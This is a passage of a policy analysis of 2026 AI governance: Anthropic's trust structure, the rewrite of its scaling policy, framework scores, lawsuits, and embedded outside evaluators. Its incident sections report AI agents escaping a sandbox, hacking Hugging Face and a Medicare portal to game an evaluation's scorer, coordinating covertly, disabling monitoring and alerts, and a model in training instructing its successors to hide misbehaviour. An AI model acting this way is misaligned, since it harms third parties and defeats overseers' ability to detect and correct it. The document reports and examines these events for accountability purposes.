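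He was also describing the company before it published its S-1. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. On his account, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the people with the most influence may care more about the mission than a typical investor would. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's leaders and staff could defeat their trustees with a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff defeated their board in November 2023 by threatening to resign.

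The law gives outsiders little help in enforcing the trust agreement. The Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Morley and colleagues write that the agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough. The attorneys general of California and Delaware hold written commitments from OpenAI, but neither is listed among the Trust's enforcers.

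### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The Trust and the share classes determine who sits on the board. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out what it should do about a dangerous model. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, more or less invented this kind of framework.

The original policy assigned models to safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. If Anthropic's models were about to outgrow its safeguards, the company had to strengthen them before going further. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models. The hypothetical developer would have had to check whether its model had reached a new level and, if so, stop training if the safeguards for that level weren't ready.

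Supporters compared adopting such policies to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them. One longtime critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

Version 3.0 of the safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safeguards it plans to develop, and Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers from its models. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

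The old rule depended on what Anthropic's models could do and how good its safeguards were. The new rule also depends on how far behind its rivals are. Outsiders would find that gap hard to verify because developers keep their best models private for months, and even Anthropic could only estimate it.

The change fits what Anthropic has long said about competition. Morley and colleagues explain that the founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Anthropic has argued that effective safety research requires frontier models, which commercial success helps to pay for. On this view, a company that stops alone also loses its influence over the industry. Mowshowitz finds the same reasoning in the S-1, where Anthropic accepts evaluators working inside the company but holds that any slowing of the frontier must be industry-wide, as its chief executive,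 Dario Amodei, had argued in September.

Whether or not money influenced the rewrite, a long pause would be expensive for Anthropic. By November 2026 its commitments had reached about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Some of its cloud contracts require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity. At the offering price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

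Critics reply that a promise is useful only if it holds when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic can release itself from its safety policy by publishing a new version. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Anthropic never explained clearly how it would decide to stop scaling. The essay also claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of capabilities, then pushed it without acknowledging a change of policy.

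Some of this criticism is too harsh. A safety policy from 2023 was bound to need revision, and a company that no longer intends to pause alone should say so instead of leaving the old promise in place. But the critics are right about the lead condition. If every developer adopted it, none of them would have to pause in a close race, which is when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

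### How the frameworks compare

Anthropic's policy scored 34%, the highest of the twelve companies' frameworks in the most detailed comparison of these documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%.

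The study also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The combined framework would score 54% overall. This equals the unweighted average of the four figures in the last column, which suggests that the four dimensions count equally. Individual criteria have their own weights, so a company's score depends partly on what the assessors considered important.

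Governance covers risk decisions, advice and challenge to the people making them, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. It has the largest gap between normal and best practice, perhaps because companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being invented. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, while Anthropic got 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got 25% each for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks also didn't specify clearly who had the final decision or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

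Stelling and colleagues found that several developers already measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has made a sensible update or backed away from its commitments without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

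The scores measure what a company has written down, so a developer that publishes an excellent policy will score well even if it ignores that policy, and careful engineers will not prevent a low score if the policy is vague. The assessors checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. Scoring involved judgement, but they published their quotations and reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion so that others could disagree. Anthropic's score of 34% means that outsiders have more written commitments to hold it to than they have for the median developer, not that it is about twice as safe.

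Those scores date from December 2025, and Anthropic replaced the top-scoring document with version 3.0 less than three months later. The study's benchmark includes a commitment to pause development or deployment when a company cannot achieve the necessary controls, so version 3.0 would presumably lose points on that criterion. The Risk Reports might earn some back on transparency.

### Who approves changes and who could enforce the policy

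Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust. Consultation lets the trustees object but gives them no veto. Their main leverage is the power to replace four directors, though the founders and employees might overrule them. *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, reports that the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report. If so, the trustees could get a second opinion on the evidence without removing a director.

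California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and the vaguer the framework, the harder a violation is to prove. A company that removes a promise to pause from its framework can no longer be fined under this provision for breaking that promise.

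Stockholders have a little more power than before the listing, because holders of $2 million in shares can now sue over the directors' balancing duty, as they could at OpenAI if it were listed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that pursuing its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That warning would make it harder for an investor to complain about a pause, but it doesn't help an investor who wants one.

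## The 2026 agent incidents: who found out, who was told and who acted

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. The models were working as agents, meaning that they carried out many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. Outsiders have much less power over testing than over a public release, so the incidents show what each layer of authority could do at the stage where it was weakest.

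### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to the company's preliminary account, summarised in Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an intermediary server. They then used further flaws and credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and obtained information that could help them cheat on the evaluation. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

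OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Fortune's coverage and later accounts of California's lawsuit give these dates.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 7 |
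| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident | 8 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | 44 |
| 30 September | California's attorney general serves a subpoena | 79 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 |

Hugging Face detected the intruders and stopped them on its own servers. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI then told the public within a day, so most of its delay was in noticing. The state alleges that this delay was longer than a week, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computing resources.

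One reason may be how developers monitor their models. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

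The August reports appeared 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation's scorer operated, rather than to steal the answer keys. If METR is right, locking the answers away more securely would not have removed the reason for the attack, so the outside investigators added information that matters for preventing a repeat. But OpenAI commissioned one of the independent reports itself, according to its spokesperson in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

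OpenAI had not planned to release the prototype, so its Safety and Security Committee had no release to halt. Even if the committee's approval right extends to testing, it would have had to know that the sandbox was unsafe to halt the testing, and OpenAI's engineers apparently did not know this.

### The Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government in September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October.

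If we go by the months alone, OpenAI took between one and three months to find the access. It may then have told the government almost immediately or waited up to seven and a half weeks, since the case was in the news by 23 September. That date comes from press reports cited in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit that four advocacy groups brought against five AI developers. In total, nine to sixteen weeks passed before OpenAI told the government, and the hearing came within two months of that notice.

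How much the agent saw is less certain. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes non-public data from Australian government websites. California's lawyers write of foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", but this does not establish that an agent read anyone's medical records.

The Australian case is in some ways more worrying than the larger attack. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days and could defend itself. Australia learned of its incident from OpenAI, whose agent was responsible, and only after the July breach gave OpenAI a reason to review its models' past activity. OpenAI deserves some credit for looking and for telling a government that might otherwise not have found out. Any delay between discovering the problem and reporting it is harder to defend, because OpenAI would have spent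 those weeks knowing about a weakness in a public health system without telling the people responsible for fixing it.

On 16 September, a week before the Australian story broke, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the company promised to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

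### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anadolu Agency, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. The earliest problem was therefore at least three months old by the time of the disclosure. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. The advocacy groups' complaint says that an Anthropic model also filed a false report with the Philadelphia police and that Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The groups are also suing Google, Meta and SpaceX, and cite reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and similar events. Those totals probably include trivial events as well as serious ones. The incidents that open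 the complaint all involve OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so it begins with much weaker evidence against the other three companies. Reuters found that developers often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

### Inquiries in Washington and Canberra

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can demand documents before it brings a case. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The FTC's authority does not depend on any law about AI, but it gives the agency no routine access to a developer's training logs. The agency would also struggle to bring a case against a developer that made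 no misleading claims and harmed no consumers.

In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Congress may investigate any subject it could legislate on, and its committees can subpoena witnesses and documents. A committee can embarrass a company and write a bill, but it cannot fine the company or order it to stop a test.

Australia's parliament used a similar power to question witnesses about the Medicare access. But OpenAI, which owned the agent and the logs and employed the engineers who could explain them, is in San Francisco, where an Australian summons has little practical force. The hearing therefore depended heavily on the company's cooperation.

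Several American attorneys general have also said they are investigating breaches linked to OpenAI's models. Eight states had already sued the company in October over the harm they say ChatGPT does to its users. California was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His office alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also asks the court to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance and end it.

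Neither claim is brought under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The state had already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet that law's threshold for reporting (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The suit also does not seek to enforce the 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring. When Bonta announced that agreement, he said it would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Less than thirteen months later, he accused the company of putting growth first. He is suing both the business and the OpenAI Foundation, the owner whose job is to hold the business to its mission. His complaint refers to them collectively as "OpenAI" and makes the same accusations against both.

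#### Deception

OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. California alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, identifies one of those policies as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety framework that calls for continuous monitoring.

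If the court accepts this argument, a voluntary safety framework will become partly enforceable. OpenAI's own description of how it monitors its agents would become the legal standard, without a statute to set one. The drawback is that a developer could reduce its legal exposure by promising less, as it can with fines under SB 53.

#### Public nuisance

The nuisance claim does not depend on promises. In California, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

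In its press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is the familiar economic case for regulation, but the claim may be harder to prove because the agents attacked particular organisations and the state has to show that they affected the public more widely. The state argues that any service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. A judge might find that too speculative, or might decide that hundreds of uncontrolled agents on the open internet are enough of a danger.

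The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), a "warning shot". Bonta's office calls it "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had deliberately omitted or removed safeguards from the models it was testing. Both descriptions can be true. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he thought it was the first time that something so autonomous had carried out such an attack (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), but a company can foresee a kind of accident that has never happened. Testers have a reason to remove safeguards, since they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to do so.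 But removing them makes the sandbox the main protection for everyone else, and OpenAI's sandbox had a flaw.

#### The 80 incidents

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are losses of control that the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" makes the others sound similar. Some may have been minor, but others clearly were not, including one in which a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

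The state says it cannot assess the rest because OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. If this is accurate, the state had obtained little through its subpoenas beyond what OpenAI had already published.

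#### What the state wants

Bonta is asking for a court order that would make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. This would mean monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, restore money or property it gained through unfair competition, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

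The penalties could be tiny. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the Foundation and one by the business, they would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted misleading statements, or the customers who relied on them. The court order matters more, because it would give a judge authority over the testing of unreleased models, which no agency now supervises. But the order would come slowly, and the judge would need technical help to know whether OpenAI was complying.

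California also has money at stake. AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reports that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might be more reluctant to seek an order that slows these companies down.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards across OpenAI's research systems, notices to affected organisations and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

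The complaint about unequal treatment has some substance. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but by mid-November he had sued only OpenAI. Still, the Hugging Face attack was by far the largest of the known incidents, and only OpenAI is accused of stonewalling. One company can also mislead the public about how well it is handling a problem that the whole industry shares.

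Pusateri's account of OpenAI's openness and the state's allegation of secrecy can both be true. OpenAI published a great deal about the incident that the victim had already made public. The dispute is about dozens of other incidents, where OpenAI largely decides what others learn. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Who had a duty to tell whom

SB 53 already required OpenAI to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. But most incidents count as critical under the law only if they involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and hundreds of agents breaking into a company did not qualify. New York's law, which sets a shorter reporting deadline, does not take effect until January 2027.

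When personal information is exposed, data-breach laws generally require the organisation that held it to give notice. In the Medicare case that was the Australian government, which could not warn anyone about an intrusion it had not noticed. These laws were written with human thieves in mind, who could not be expected to report themselves, but a developer whose agent breaks in holds the best evidence of what happened.

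Under the 2025 agreement, one of Bonta's officials could have asked OpenAI's senior staff at a quarterly meeting whether any agents had escaped, but OpenAI had no specific duty to raise the subject.

Before an investigation began, no authority had a clear right to see the logs, or to know that agents had left a sandbox if they did no reportable harm. Officials also had no right to a running total of such events. The clearest case is probably the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. There was no outside victim to report it, as Hugging Face had done, so OpenAI could have kept the incident to itself.

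OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. On 22 August it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get around other organisations' security (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Monitoring would help a developer notice an escape sooner, but it would not by itself give officials the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California must also ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

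An investigator can use a subpoena to obtain more information than any of these duties requires, but must first know enough to issue one. Bonta opened his formal investigation in September, after Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside research groups had published accounts of the attack.

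## Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

California's investigators had to reconstruct from outside the company what OpenAI's agents had done. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to internal models, records or staff. Such an evaluator might see a problem before investigators need a subpoena. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the nonprofit that had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, nearly the same access as its own employees. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations a month later, on the day California sued the company. Both programmes are voluntary, and each company chose its own evaluators.

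### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, developers mostly brought in outside evaluators after post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) and shortly before public launch. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many in the field think this is too late, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers.

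Training can teach a model bad behaviour that is hard to find afterwards. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. An evaluator who has only the finished model would need to provoke this behaviour again to find it. An evaluator who also has checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) can look for when the behaviour began and see what the training was rewarding at the time.

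Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI on this effect. Apollo and OpenAI also found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. A good result in a final test may therefore reflect only the model's ability to detect what the testers want. Records of the model's ordinary work inside the company are harder to fake in this way.

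Some models never reach a final test at all, such as the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders also need internal records to check what a company says about its own tests. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a model that scores well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only the training data and logs can show whether the developer trained it to pass that particular test.

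Apollo's researchers and others believe that permanent outside evaluators could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible but hard to prove, because OpenAI's own engineers had far more access than any evaluator and did not notice the problem in time. An outsider would have helped only by questioning the staff's assumption that the sandbox was sealed.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators as the first step in a wider plan to slow AI development. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

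Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The four areas were:

- safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use
- the most important safeguards
- dangerous capabilities
- serious incidents of misaligned behaviour

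Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the principles, which call for clearly defined, agreed assessments and access proportionate to legal, security and intellectual-property constraints. Employees have much broader access. A new employee can usually look into something odd that nobody mentioned when she was hired, but an assessor with a fixed set of agreed questions may have to ask permission.

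In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, fearing that the findings might reveal trade secrets. METR responded by proposing private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a day later, on 15 October. A person familiar with the talks said that the company had become more open in negotiations, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV.

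### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

The METR team has office space, company laptops and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment (making models do what their developers intend). METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and company practices without approval.

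Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to the evaluators. Of these, the exclusion of model architecture is the most likely to affect a risk assessment. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

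METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says that once the review is finished, it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. A narrow start may be justified on this subject, since a careless report could help someone build a weapon. But SecureBio needs permission to publish anything, whereas METR only has to accept specific cuts.

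The consulting firm Accenture is a more awkward choice because it has business ties to Anthropic. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models, run adversarial tests and check whether models behave as intended. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and Accenture already has a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

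### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI divided its programme by subject. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests can detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

METR is due to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI selected the run, but METR would set its own priorities within it. It would have access to checkpoints, records of what the model did during training and testing, and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of the monitors themselves. It acknowledged in a footnote that the first would be "less expansive" than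 METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.)

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means studying a model's internal workings. It will monitor training runs and help debug them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as a check on the company in the way that METR or Apollo might be.

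The three arrangements with the most detailed terms compare as follows.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, in place since October 2026 | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Question | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about subversion | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work |
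| Models and records | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Relevant code, data and checkpoints for agreed models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto | Two public reports | Nothing about internal-only models |
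| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| If they disagree | METR can object publicly without revealing what was cut | Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions | OpenAI's executives, then the Foundation's safety committee |

Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI could help the company's Safety and Security Committee, which otherwise relies heavily on what managers tell it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the committee will receive the complete findings without redactions. Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee. OpenAI still decides which documents and models Transluce sees, but managers won't be able to edit the findings that the committee reads.

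The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, including its raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). If that model is the most deceptive of the group, Transluce cannot publish that finding, though the committee will know. Transluce expects a broader assessment to follow in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

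### How Apollo's terms would work in practice

Apollo's team will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Suppose the hypothetical training run, in which a model opened unnecessary network connections and deleted log entries, took place at OpenAI during the pilot.

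Apollo would have a good chance of finding the problem if the run were covered by the agreed models and dates, because OpenAI has promised to share monitoring systems, flagged behaviours and training data for the first stage of the work, and Apollo can send its own queries to checkpoints. Otherwise, Apollo would have to ask for more access. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information just because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

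Suppose an engineer who saw the alert wants to tell Apollo about it. She can if she is on OpenAI's list of approved staff. Otherwise, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story by NPR. If she believes her managers are ignoring a danger, she may well decide not to approach Apollo.

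Apollo can publish what an approved employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own independent evidence. This rule is reasonable in that employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is weak evidence for a public accusation. But it also gives OpenAI some control over its staff's testimony. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

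OpenAI could then ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its report, which might leave a conclusion that readers have to take on trust. Apollo rightly regards the right to describe the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement, because a regulator who reads "OpenAI removed the evidence for this finding" at least knows what to ask for.

At Anthropic, the same engineer could walk over to METR's desks. METR could then look for the alert in the company's internal tools and publish an account of the incident, with cuts only in the agreed categories.

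### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Transluce said in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

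Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but should also say clearly that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its obligations under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September that calls for outside auditors, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". This may be true, and access to the largest reinforcement-learning run is valuable. But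 Altman had compared evaluators to employees, and few employees need their employer's approval before discussing their work with a colleague.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety made the dispute more bitter. All three later said they worried the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. When OpenAI announced the programme, he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access and are not just hired to do a specific job.

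In its statement to NPR, OpenAI defended the programme and gave no reason for the dismissals. Boise State Public Radio doesn't claim that OpenAI fired the three because of their views on evaluators, and their public criticism came after they were fired. Korbak's experience gives weight to his criticism of the terms, but it doesn't show why he lost his job.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute fund METR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce is also refusing payment for its pilot, but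 OpenAI covers the cost of computing, equipment and workspace.

An evaluator that refuses payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs the company to invite it back. METR's reputation rests partly on having seen things that other outsiders haven't, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose another evaluator next time. A law guaranteeing access would solve this problem more completely than donations could.

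Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic's stated criteria say evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees for its survival, but the partners who run the joint business group have a strong incentive to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled standards for access, reporting or funding, and says it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

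Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of good motives, since Goodfire's owners gave up a fortune. A sceptic might add that OpenAI could consider buying its assessor again.

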